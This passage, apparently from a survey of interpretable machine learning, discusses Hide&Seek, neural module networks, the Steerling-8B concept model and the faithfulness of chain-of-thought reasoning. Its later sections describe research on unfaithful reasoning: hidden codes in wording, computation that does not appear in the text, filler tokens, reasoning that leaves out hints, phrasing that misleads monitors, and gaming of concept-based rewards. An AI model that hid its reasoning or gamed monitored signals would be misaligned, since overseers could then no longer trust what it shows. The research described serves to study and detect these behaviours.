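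*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) changes what the predictor receives in place of the unselected features. Earlier methods usually replace them with zeros, which lets the predictor detect which features are missing. In the paper's example, a café's profits depend on different drinks in warm and cold weather. A selector could set the temperature to zero on every warm day, and the predictor would learn that zero means warm. The explanation would then leave out the temperature on those days.

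Hide&Seek replaces each unselected feature with a value drawn at random from the data. A temperature of 12°C could then be real or a replacement, and the predictor can't easily distinguish the two. The selector and predictor can therefore train together, and unlike REAL-X's predictor, Hide&Seek's doesn't have to handle every possible subset of features. Ellinson and colleagues found no leakage in their experiments, even with highly correlated features.

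In theory, the guarantee requires replacement values that fit the selected features, which are hard to generate. Hide&Seek draws each feature separately, so a predictor could learn to spot implausible combinations, such as 30°C and heavy snow. The experiments covered artificial data, credit records, digits and gene measurements. Text would probably be a harder test, because a random word in a sentence is easy to notice.

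### Neural module networks

In a neural module network, a parser turns each question or statement into a program, and small networks called modules carry out its steps. For the statement "All the dogs are black", the program is

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

The *find* module should locate every dog, *filter* should keep the black ones, and *count* should count each group. If a photograph shows three dogs and two of them are black, the program compares 3 with 2 and returns "false". Each module passes its result to the next, so the intermediate results feed into the prediction, and anyone can inspect them.

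However, training usually rewards only the final answer, and the modules can split the computation in different ways and still produce the same answer. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) show a network that gives the right answer about the dogs even though *find* missed one of them. The *find* module was also doing some of the filtering that *filter* was meant to do.

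Earlier studies had mostly judged the modules from a few examples, but Subramanian and colleagues measured them on two datasets. In one of these, NLVR2, the network decides whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of photographs. For 536 examples, annotators drew boxes around the objects that each module should return. A module's box counted as correct if the module gave it a probability above 0.5 and its overlap with an annotated box was more than half of their combined area. The researchers supplied the correct programs, so the parser could not cause errors.

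| Design | Accuracy of answers | F1 score of intermediate results |
|---|---|---|
| *Count* can use image features | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| *Count* adds up the boxes' probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| *Count* also allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with words stripped of context | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, with pretraining on labelled boxes | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

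The highest possible F1 score was 0.89, because the object detector didn't propose a suitable box for every object. The first design in the table was almost as accurate as an ordinary network without modules, which answered 71.7% of the examples correctly, but the design's intermediate results were nearly worthless as explanations. Strict scoring accounts for part of the shortfall. When Subramanian and colleagues stopped penalising boxes that overlapped the right object by slightly too little, the lowest score rose to 0.25 and the highest to 0.62.

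### What improved the modules

The largest gain from a single change came from restricting *count* so that it could no longer use image features. With those features, it could look for the dogs itself instead of relying on the readable probabilities from *find*. In one case *find* gave meaningless probabilities to most boxes, yet *count* still returned the correct number, three. Making *count* simply add up the probabilities prevents this, but twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each then count as one object. The version that allows for overlaps also learns to ignore such boxes, and it needs fewer than 300 weights.

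A similar problem arose because the word representations came from a language model, in which each word's representation also contains information about its neighbours. For a sentence about llamas eating, *find* located no llamas, presumably because it was searching for eating llamas and the photograph showed none. Hiding the other words and recomputing the representation fixed this case.

The pretraining used another dataset, in which objects already had labelled boxes. An auxiliary loss penalised *find* and *filter* for choosing the wrong boxes. This raised the F1 score from 0.28 to 0.36 while accuracy stayed at 69.6%. The modules occupied the same places in the same programs, so neither the architecture nor the accuracy could have revealed the difference. The loss brought the modules closer to their intended meaning, which their position on the prediction path had not done. Even so, the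 best score was little more than half the maximum, and the modules did much worse on rare objects. *Find* averaged 0.71 on dogs and 0.05 on safety pins.

The questions in the other dataset, DROP, require counting, sorting or arithmetic on the contents of a paragraph. Here a module spreads probability over the paragraph's words. For each passage it should find, its score increases by −log of the probability it puts there, so lower scores are better. A probability of 0.5 on the right passage adds 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6.

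Without module supervision, the average score on 215 annotated questions was 11.2. Subramanian and colleagues then added a loss for the modules that find numbers and dates, using targets from simple rules rather than from annotators. The average fell to 6.5, and the network's answers improved slightly. Other modules also improved, including *find*, whose score fell from 13.7 to 7.6.

The choice of modules mattered here too. One optional module, *extract-answer*, takes the answer straight from the paragraph, bypassing all the readable steps. In networks trained without example programs, removing it improved the module score from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better) but reduced the F1 score of the answers from 63.5 to 60.8 out of 100. Leaving out a necessary module also did harm, because another module then had to do its job and no longer matched its own name. For example, to find the longest touchdown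 in a football report, *find* should return all the touchdowns and a sorting module should pick the longest. Without the sorting module, *find* has to pick the longest itself.

The evidence is mixed on whether networks handle new kinds of question better when their modules do their intended jobs. On DROP, Subramanian and colleagues trained networks on questions about maximums and tested them on questions about minimums. Module supervision raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3. On NLVR2, they tested networks on longer programs and new combinations of modules, and the least faithful network tended to do best. Good performance on unfamiliar questions is therefore not a reliable sign that the modules do what their names suggest.

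## Steerling-8B: a language model with concepts in its output layer

Neural module networks build each answer from a few named steps. Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, has tried something similar in Steerling-8B, a general language model with more than 33,000 named concepts. The model has about 8 billion weights and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The company describes it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* and has produced almost all the published evidence about it.

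Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. Most language models write one token after another, but a diffusion model starts with a row of blanks, here 64 at a time, and fills them in over several steps. The concept layer doesn't depend on diffusion, and the paper also tests it on models that write one token at a time. Because it works with blanks, Steerling-8B has learned what a missing word looks like, which makes it more meaningful to ask how an answer would change without some word of the prompt.

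### Labelling the training text

Nobody could label a trillion tokens by hand, so the company built a pipeline called Atlas, which uses language models for the labelling.

1. Atlas splits 6.6 million sampled documents into 44 million short chunks. An open language model, Mistral-Small-3.1, tags each chunk with 10 to 15 short phrases about its topic, purpose and tone. This produces about 14 million different tags.
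2. It sorts the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" end up together. It discards about 17,000 incoherent clusters, has the language model name the others, and merges near-duplicates.
3. A smaller model learns to predict these concepts from text and then labels the whole corpus, about 11 billion chunks.

The final list has 33,732 concepts. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?*, a developer's account of running the model, gives law, medicine, humor and politeness as examples.

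The labels become less accurate at each step. A language model judged how strongly each label was present in its chunk, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central). The original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts derived from them 3.50, and the smaller model's predictions 2.94. The paper counts any score of 2 or more as a success, but the judge's instructions describe a 2 as "weakly present". The smaller model's average is just below "moderately present", although human raters scored matched samples of the earlier labels about 0.4 points higher than the judge did. Steerling-8B learns each concept as Atlas applies it, so it also learns Atlas's mistakes.

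### Splitting a token's score

In an ordinary language model, the transformer (the main stack of layers) outputs a list of hidden values, h. In Steerling-8B, h has 4,096 numbers. The output layer has a list of weights for each token. To get a token's score, or *logit*, it multiplies each value in h by the matching weight and adds up the products. The token with the highest logit is the most likely.

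The concept module sits between the transformer and the output layer, and splits h into three parts:

h = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

A small network reads h and gives each known concept a value between 0 and 1. Each concept has an *embedding*, a learned list of 4,096 numbers. The known part is the sum of these embeddings, each multiplied by its concept's value. The unknown part has the same form but uses 101,196 concepts that the model learns without labels. The residual is the rest of h. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts can contribute to a token.

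The output layer only multiplies and adds, so each logit splits in the same way. A known concept contributes

value × (embedding · token's weights)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products.

Suppose the model has to fill the blank in "The judge reduced the ___". The numbers in this example are invented. The concept "criminal law" has a value of 0.5, and the dot product of its embedding with the output weights is 6 for "sentence" and 1 for "price". The concept therefore adds 3.0 to the logit for "sentence" and 0.5 to the logit for "price".

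| Part | "sentence" | "price" |
|---|---|---|
| Known: criminal law | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Known: formal tone | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| All unknown concepts | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Residual | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Logit | 9.0 | 8.0 |

We can calculate exactly from the breakdown that deleting the criminal-law row changes the logits to 6.0 for "sentence" and 7.5 for "price", so the choice changes to "price". A large contribution doesn't always affect the choice, though. "Formal tone" is the second-largest named contribution to "sentence", but it adds 1.5 to both words, so deleting it leaves "sentence" ahead by the same margin.

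### Why the sum is always exact

The three parts always add up to h because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave out. The output layer therefore receives exactly what the transformer produced, as an appendix to the paper acknowledges. With the residual included, the logits are the same as they would be without the concept module.

Suppose the module had wrongly given "criminal law" a value of 0. The residual would then make up the difference, rising from 0.5 to 3.5 for "sentence" and from 1.0 to 1.5 for "price". The logits would still be 9.0 and 8.0, so the model would give the same answer with a different explanation.

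In the removal test, therefore, deleting one concept's term while holding the residual fixed changes the logits, but deleting the whole module and passing h straight through does not. Anyone could break down a finished model just as exactly by choosing some directions, subtracting them from h and calling the remainder a residual. Steerling-8B is formally a strong design, but the exact sum is not evidence that its concepts account for much of the model's output.

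As in a self-explaining network, many different combinations of concept values could produce the same h, because 134,928 embeddings can't all be independent when each is a list of only 4,096 numbers. The paper argues that giving each concept its own embedding avoids the problem of overlapping features in ordinary models, but these embeddings still overlap. The unknown concepts overlap even more, because the company saves memory by building all their embeddings from 256 shared directions.

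### Losses that support the concepts

Training has to make the concepts more than bookkeeping. It adds three losses to the usual language-modelling loss:

- **Concept loss** compares the known concepts with the Atlas labels. A label says only that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, so the loss uses the probability that it occurs at least once. If a chunk had three blanks and the values there were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.
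- **Reconstruction loss** trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what is left of h after subtracting the correct known ones. If both parts were perfect, the residual would be zero.
- **Independence loss** penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts, so that the unknown concepts don't repeat what the named ones already express.

Training also sets random parts of the residual to zero, at a rate of 10% in the main run and 30% later, so that the model can't rely on it completely. During the main run, training replaces the predicted known concepts with the correct ones, every time at first and half the time from the midpoint on. This teaches the output layer to work with concepts that match their labels, and makes the task loss less likely to cause leakage.

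In the main run, the reconstruction and independence losses update only the network that computes the unknown concepts, so that network resembles a post-hoc explainer in this respect. The concept loss does update the transformer, but unlike in FLINT, the component it supports is also on the prediction path.

The company's experiment with two models of about 1.5 billion weights each shows how much training matters. The models had the same architecture and were about equally capable. The company measured "concept alignment" by having a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how well the tokens that a concept promotes match its name. Alignment reached about 3.7 when training continued to use the correct concepts half the time, but stayed near 2.6 when training phased them out completely.

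### The five conditions

The paper calls a model *inherently interpretable* if its explanations meet five conditions. A model is inherently interpretable only relative to particular explanations and particular changes to the model or its input.

| Condition | Requirement | What Steerling-8B's architecture secures |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation are part of the computation | Yes, though the residual can make up for any of them |
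| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of a change before anyone makes it | Only for edits to a term in the final sum |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for that kind of change | No, this depends on the training |
| Interpretation | The descriptions of the variables are accurate | No, this needs measurement |
| Coverage | The explained part makes up at least a chosen share of the prediction, and the rest is reported | The reporting, but not the share |

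The agreement doesn't extend to changes in the prompt. If "judge" becomes "shopkeeper", the transformer produces a new h and every concept's value can change, so the original table of contributions doesn't predict the new logits. Similarly, a self-explaining network's breakdown doesn't predict the effect of editing a photograph.

Validity is a reasonable demand that many post-hoc methods don't address. To estimate how much a prompt word mattered, Steerling-8B's explainer gradually turns a blank into that word and adds up the effects. The model was trained extensively on both ends of this path. The paper says the model was also trained on the states in between, but these are numerical blends of a blank and a word, which don't occur in ordinary training.

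The paper acknowledges that a model can meet the first three conditions and still mislead people through leakage, for example when a concept called "sports" also carries information about gender.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* accordingly calls inherent interpretability "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries, not a global claim", and Guide Labs' own summary of the paper says that Steerling-8B is "not a fully transparent model". Guide Labs was less careful in an earlier post, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, which said that the module "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". That description is hard to reconcile with a residual and 101,196 unlabelled concepts.

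The company has also scaled back its claims about training data. In its release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs promised to trace each output to the training data that "drove" it. The paper says the tool only retrieves similar passages and doesn't show that they influenced the output.

### Whether the names fit

The human study tested the Atlas names. For each concept, the company listed words that were unusually common in the chunks with that label. A word that made up 1% of the words in those chunks but only 0.01% of all words would have a "lift" of 100.

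Nine people looked at such lists for 100 concepts, without seeing the Atlas names. They judged the words to be a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, borderline in 27%, and incoherent or noisy in 17%. They also wrote their own names for the concepts. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts from 1 to 5, without knowing where the names came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 and the human-written names 3.50. Names of other concepts with similar labels averaged 2.72, and names of neighbours in the concept taxonomy 2.08.

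This is good evidence that Atlas doesn't just give plausible names to meaningless clusters. But the word lists came from labelled text, not from Steerling-8B, so the study shows that "criminal law" is a sensible name for a group of passages. It doesn't show that the model's criminal-law value represents only criminal law.

Guide Labs also reports that Steerling-8B detects known concepts in new text with an AUC of 96.2%. AUC is the chance that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing would give 50%. The model scored 3.77 for concept alignment before instruction tuning. The judge's instructions describe a 3 as partial agreement with significant noise and a 4 as mostly correct. So the concepts' values generally respond to the right text and promote related words. Neither result rules out that a concept's value also carries other information.

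The unknown concepts have no names to test. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* interprets an unknown concept by looking at the words that the concept's embedding promotes most. This post-hoc description shows what the concept does to the output, but not what in the input activated it.

### How much the concepts carry

The paper's main measure of coverage is concept contribution, the share of the total size of a logit's parts that comes from concepts. This share was 85.1% after the main training run, 87.6% after a further 150 billion tokens of training, and 89.3% after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests.

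These figures combine known and unknown concepts. In the invented example, concept contribution for "sentence" is (4.5 + 4.0) / 9.0, or 94%, although the known concepts supply only half of the logit. The reconstruction loss also makes a high score easier to reach, because it trains the unknown concepts to reproduce whatever the known ones leave out. If they did this well enough, the score would be near 100% even if the known concepts contributed almost nothing.

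A more direct test is to delete the residual. Guide Labs did this with the finished model and reports only a small effect on several benchmarks. But individual answers can change while accuracy stays the same, which the Sidechannel Independence Score would detect. In a separate experiment in the paper, Guide Labs trained a model with about 1.5 billion weights without a residual from the start. It scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, compared with 36% for a model with a residual. The company considered this drop too large and kept the residual.

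These two results don't necessarily conflict, since the models differed in size and training. Even if the residual is unnecessary, unnamed concepts could still make up most of the explanation. The most important test for a reader would be to remove both the residual and the unnamed concepts, then measure how well the model performs with only its named concepts.

### Steering

If the embeddings represent their concepts, adding one to the model's hidden values should change what the model writes about. In the steering tests, which used 72 randomly chosen concepts, the company added each concept's embedding at several layers of the transformer. A language model then gave the resulting text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for its quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

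| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After main training, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After main training, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After main training, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After further training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting did, but it produced worse text. After the main run, roughly a third of the concepts never became active in the concept module, however strongly the company injected them. The paper's explanation is that training had never included injected concepts. Putting concepts on the prediction path was not enough to make them reliable controls.

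The company then added short phases of *steering training*, which inject a concept and reward the model for activating it and producing words typical of it. In a trial, this raised the combined score from 1.09 to 1.19 with little change on the capability benchmarks. Even so, the final model's combined score with steering was about the same as the earlier version's with a simple prompt.

These tests provide limited evidence about the explanations. The embedding enters the transformer before the concept module, so the tests don't check whether the module's breakdown of an ordinary sentence was right. The steering phases also trained the model to write about a concept whenever that concept's embedding appears. A model could learn to respond to this signal but rely on quite different information when nobody is steering it.

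### The cost of a concept layer

To measure how much adding concepts hurts performance, the company trained small models, both standard and diffusion, with and without concepts. It then compared how quickly the best achievable loss fell as computing power increased.

| Type of model | Fall in loss from ten times the compute, without concepts | With concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Usual kind | 13% | 15% |
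| Diffusion | 11% | 15% |

These percentages follow from the slopes that *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports, and they imply that the penalty for using concepts shrinks with scale. The paper attributes the steeper improvement mainly to a disadvantage in the smallest models. The concept list has the same length at every size, so the module accounts for about 89% of the weights in a model whose transformer has 10 million weights, but only about 4% in Steerling-8B. The paper therefore claims only that the penalty is small and fixed.

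The paper says that the comparison covers three orders of magnitude of compute, but this seems true only if Steerling-8B is included. The compute budgets of the small models span a factor of about 17 for those without concepts and 31 for those with them. Steerling-8B used almost 250 times as much compute as the largest of these budgets, and it has no matching model without concepts. Its loss was 2.72, close to the 2.61 predicted from the small models with concepts. So the company could predict the loss of a large model with concepts fairly well, but it didn't directly measure how the concepts affected loss at that size.

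The measures of interpretability also improved with scale among the small models. The company's forecasts for Steerling-8B were close for three of the four measures. The fourth, the overlap between known and unknown concepts (lower is better), was 1.55. The paper presents this as better than expected because a forecast from compute alone gave 2.16. But it was worse than the 0.62 given by a second forecast, which also used model size and the amount of data and fitted the small models better. The overlap rose to 2.86 after instruction tuning.

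The next table compares Steerling-8B with other open models of similar size. Each score is an average percentage across seven benchmarks for the base models and six for the instruction-tuned models.

| Model | Training compute | Base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 37.4 |
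| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | – |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 55.4 |

According to the paper, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of its peers on average. That is roughly true when comparing base models, where the peers average 57.8, but the gaps vary widely. LLaDA is probably the fairest comparison because it is also a diffusion model and used only about twice the compute. It scored 10 points higher than Steerling-8B as a base model and 21 points higher after instruction tuning.

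The concepts don't explain the whole gap, because the paper describes other problems in the main training run. That run included little mathematics or code, and it eventually hid so many words that the model's general knowledge declined. Later training repaired much of this damage. These results show that a model with a concept layer can be reasonably capable, but we can't tell from them how much better it would have been without one.

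### Outside assessments

Few independent assessments exist yet. *Steerling-8B*, a sceptical forum post about the first release, compares the design to placing a sparse autoencoder before the output layer. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's hidden values from a small number of learned features, usually after the model has finished training. The comparison fits the unknown concepts well, because they are learned by reconstruction, but is less apt for the known concepts, which are learned from labels.

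The post also raises the suspicion that the named concepts have no causal effect on the model's decisions. This is too strong, because changing a concept's term changes the logit. But the suspicion has some basis, since the residual can make up for any concept the module misses, and the published figures don't show how much the named concepts contribute to the output.

Gao and colleagues classify other designs with residual side channels as intrinsically interpretable, while noting that they "trade partial structural fidelity for enhanced capability". They don't assess Steerling-8B, but that description seems to fit it too. A user can inspect its final sum, but the 32 transformer layers that produce the concept values are as opaque as those of any other language model. For example, a user can see that "criminal law" favoured "sentence", but not why the model gave "criminal law" a value of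 0.5.

The forum post's other objection is that the concept loss is an example of "the most forbidden technique", training on an interpretability tool. But like the head loss in RECAP, the concept loss rewards the model for making the chosen content easier to read, not for hiding it. The objection would be stronger against the plan in the paper's conclusion to reward future models for using particular concepts in their decisions. A model could earn that reward by changing the concept values people see while basing its decisions on the unknown concepts or the residual.

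## Written reasoning before and after a language model's answer

Steerling-8B explains its output with named concepts, but a language model can also write its reasons in ordinary sentences. (With a natural language autoencoder, a second model writes the text.) If the model writes its reasons after its answer, they cannot have helped to produce that answer. If it writes them before, they become part of its input and can influence the answer, although they may have no effect.

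### e-SNLI: explaining before or after the label

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) compared the two orders on the task of labelling pairs of sentences "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". The correct label for "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" and "A man is touching a truck" is "entailment", because the second sentence follows from the first. Crowdworkers wrote explanations for the pairs, and the explanation for this one was that leaning over the truck implies touching it.

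In the label-first design, a network turns the two sentences into a list of features. A classifier predicts the label from these features, and a decoder writes an explanation from the same features and the predicted label. Training minimises

α × label loss + (1 − α) × explanation loss

with α set to 0.6. This is a weak design, because the explanation loss changes the shared features but the classifier never reads the explanation.

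In the explanation-first design, one network writes an explanation of the pair, and a separately trained network predicts the label from that explanation alone. This is a strong design without a side channel.

| Design | Correct labels | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.0% | – |
| Label first | 84.0% | 34.7% |
| Explanation first | 81.6% | 49.8% |
| Explanation first, with attention | 81.7% | 64.3% |

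Camburu and colleagues graded the explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand and gave partial credit to incomplete ones. For the label-first design, they counted only the 80 pairs that the model labeled correctly.

Explaining first reduced label accuracy by a little over two points but produced much better explanations. However, the designs also differed in other ways. Camburu and colleagues chose the label-first model for its label accuracy, while they trained and chose the explanation generators in the explain-first designs only for their explanations. Adding attention improved the explanations by another 14 points. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from explaining first.

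Another of their experiments shows how a label-first explanation can mislead. A network that saw only the second sentence of each pair got 66 of 100 labels right, because the dataset contains accidental clues, such as "nobody" and "sleeping", which appear mostly in contradictions. A similar network wrote correct explanations for only about 7 of the 100 pairs. A label-first classifier can use the same clues, and its decoder will probably not mention them, because it learned to imitate people explaining what the sentences mean.

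A different weakness of the explanation-first design is that the wording of an explanation can reveal the label even when its content is wrong. A classifier that read only the human explanations chose the right label 96.8% of the time. The best explanation-first model got about 82% of the labels right but only 64% of the explanations, so its second network must often have got the right label from a faulty explanation. The rationale selector that chose between "the" and "a" had a similar fault.

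### What runs beside the written steps

A modern language model usually uses the same network to explain and to answer. A *chain of thought* is a series of steps that the model writes before its answer. The model writes one token, adds it to the input and computes the next, so the whole chain is in the input when the model starts its answer. In the notation y = g(m, r), the chain of thought is m.

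Chain-of-thought reasoning is only partly a strong design, because the side channel r is large. The question stays in the input, so the model can answer from it directly, which the second network in e-SNLI could not do. The layers also compute thousands of hidden values at every token, and later tokens can use these values as well as the words. If a chain begins "Let's work this out", the hidden values at "out" might already contain the answer, even though a reader could not infer it from the words.

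If a developer just asks a model to explain an answer it has already given, the explanation is post-hoc. If the developer instead trains the model on answers followed by explanations, the design is weakly interpretable, like the label-first network.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful and gives a test for each.

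| Failure | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc rationalisation | The model settles on an answer and then writes plausible reasons for it | Add something to the prompt that changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning acknowledges it |
| Scaffolding | The model needs the extra tokens to compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Change or remove the reasoning, and see whether performance falls |
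| Hidden code | The choice or order of words carries information that readers can't see | Paraphrase the reasoning, and see whether performance falls |

No single test detects all three failures. Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026 and found that none had reported a full set of results.

### How much 2026 models can do without writing

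The side channel has recently become much more capable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could do far more tasks than earlier models when OpenAI prevented it from writing reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute measured this on competition mathematics with a *time horizon*, which is how long people take to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. Without written reasoning, Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high if some problems were in its training data.

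A second group ran Astra on 37 benchmarks and told it to give its answer as the first token. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, they estimated its time horizon without written reasoning at between 8 minutes and an hour. The estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks. To get a usable curve, the group had to add ten imaginary benchmarks with longer problems and assume that Astra would fail them all. The scores on the real benchmarks don't depend on that assumption.

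| Benchmark, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

The two models had different instructions, so small differences between their results may not mean much. But on the first two benchmarks, Astra can now find most answers without writing any reasoning. A correct answer to such a question is therefore little evidence that the written steps produced it, although Astra may still use its reasoning when it writes some.

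OpenAI found that Astra also writes shorter chains of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol, that more of them are empty or nearly empty, and that they often leave out evidence about what the model is doing. Most of this difference disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length. According to Davies and Bearman, press reports suggest that Astra has a "looped" design that lets it do more reasoning without writing, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

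The trend may differ between companies. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic, in its latest system cards, consistently finds some unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models. The companies use different tests, so nobody can yet rank their models by how faithful their reasoning is.

### Cutting, changing and rewording the reasoning

Most of these tests go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave a language model with 175 billion weights eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought for each question. The chains were short, averaging four sentences.

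In the first test, they cut each chain after every sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence, the remaining sentences probably didn't determine it. For each cutting point, they measured how often the answer matched the one from the full chain. Their score is the area above the curve of these match rates, which is roughly one minus the average rate. If the answers matched 70% of the time on average, the score would be about 0.3. A higher score means the answer depends more on the text.

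In the second test, another model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The correct answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, and this affected the original model's answer. The model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

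| Task | Score after cutting | Score after a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy science questions (ARC) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

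Written reasoning changed the final answer to more than 60% of the algebra problems, but to fewer than 10% of the easy science questions. Answers to the logic questions depended on the reasoning more than answers in any other task except algebra, yet their accuracy rose by only one point.

An unchanged answer is ambiguous in both tests. A model might notice an inserted mistake and correct it. It might also finish a half-written calculation internally, using the method that the missing sentences would have described. Lanham and colleagues therefore say that reasoning can be post-hoc and still faithful.

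A changed answer can also mislead, because a half-finished chain of reasoning is unlike anything the model normally produces. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested this with a model that decides whether to intervene in a situation. Cutting its reasoning changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more, so part of the effect came from the odd format. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back towards the originals, which shows that the content had a modest effect. If the same applies to Lanham and colleagues' results, the cutting scores are too high, and the easy science questions depended on the reasoning even less than the score of 0.02 suggests.

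Lanham and colleagues tested whether the wording of a chain of thought hides coded information. They had a language model paraphrase the beginning of each chain without seeing the question, and the original model then wrote the rest. They didn't paraphrase the whole chain because the last sentences usually state the answer. Accuracy hardly changed, so the exact wording probably carried little information.

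Newer models show no sign yet of a full code either. OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra cannot hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. But the UK institute found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than its predecessors and uses unclear phrases more often. A reader can usually follow it, but a monitor or auditor who takes each phrase in its ordinary sense will sometimes be wrong.

### When filler helps

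In 2023, Lanham and colleagues also replaced the whole chain of reasoning with rows of dots. The dots didn't help at all, and on some tasks they slightly reduced accuracy. If the extra tokens alone were enough, the dots would have helped as much as the reasoning did.

This result no longer holds for the strongest models. In the September 2026 tests of Astra, the researchers added a list of numbers, counting up from 1, to the prompt. The numbers were irrelevant to the problem, but each gave the model's layers another position at which to compute. Baseline accuracy on competition mathematics was 77%. Counting to 10 raised it by 2 percentage points, counting to 100 by 9.5, and counting to 500 by about 12. The filler raised accuracy on science questions by less than 4 points, and it lowered the score on one task that involved strategic planning with numbers.

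So Astra can use meaningless tokens for useful calculations that do not appear in the text. It may do the same while writing a real chain of thought. Some of the chain's benefit would then come from its length, so a drop in accuracy after a tester deleted the chain would not show that the model had needed the chain's content.

### Harder tasks

A model should depend more on its written steps when it can't solve the problem without them. Lanham and colleagues tested this with addition problems, and varied the difficulty by changing how many numbers the model had to add (from 2 to 16) and how many digits each had. They compared the model's answers with and without a chain of thought. Reasoning changed the answer more often on harder problems at any given model size, and less often in larger models on any given problem.

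Results were similar on the multiple-choice questions. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion weights more often than those of the model with 175 billion. Models with fewer than 13 billion weights often depended less on their reasoning, probably because they could not benefit from it. Lanham and colleagues suggest choosing a less capable model when faithful reasoning matters, especially for easy tasks.

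Difficulty therefore has to be measured against a particular model, and a task that is hard for one model may be easy for a later one. Large sums were hard for the models of 2023, but GPT-5.5 and Astra answered every question in an arithmetic benchmark correctly without writing out any steps. Sudoku and KenKen are still hard for Astra without written steps. The number of steps can't fully explain this, because Astra also got a perfect score on a test that requires up to ten lookups in a row, each depending on the one before.

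Problems beyond this boundary are the best case for chain-of-thought explanations, because the model can't reach the answer internally and must get help from its own text. But that help may come partly from having extra tokens rather than from their content, and the model can do any step that is easy enough without writing it down. If a problem would take a person two hours and the model's horizon is 30 minutes, there could be large gaps between the written steps.

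### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Other tests change the prompt instead of the reasoning, and check whether the reasoning mentions the change. In an early study described by Lanham and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues (2023) put worked examples in the prompt that were biased towards a particular answer. The models followed the bias, but their chains of thought gave other reasons and never mentioned the examples. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, studies the same problem in models trained to reason at length before they answer.

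*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 12 such models with public weights. For 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer, it checks both the reasoning and the final reply that users see for an acknowledgement of the hint.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| In both | 32.3% |
| Only in the final reply | 0.5% |
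| In neither | 11.8% |

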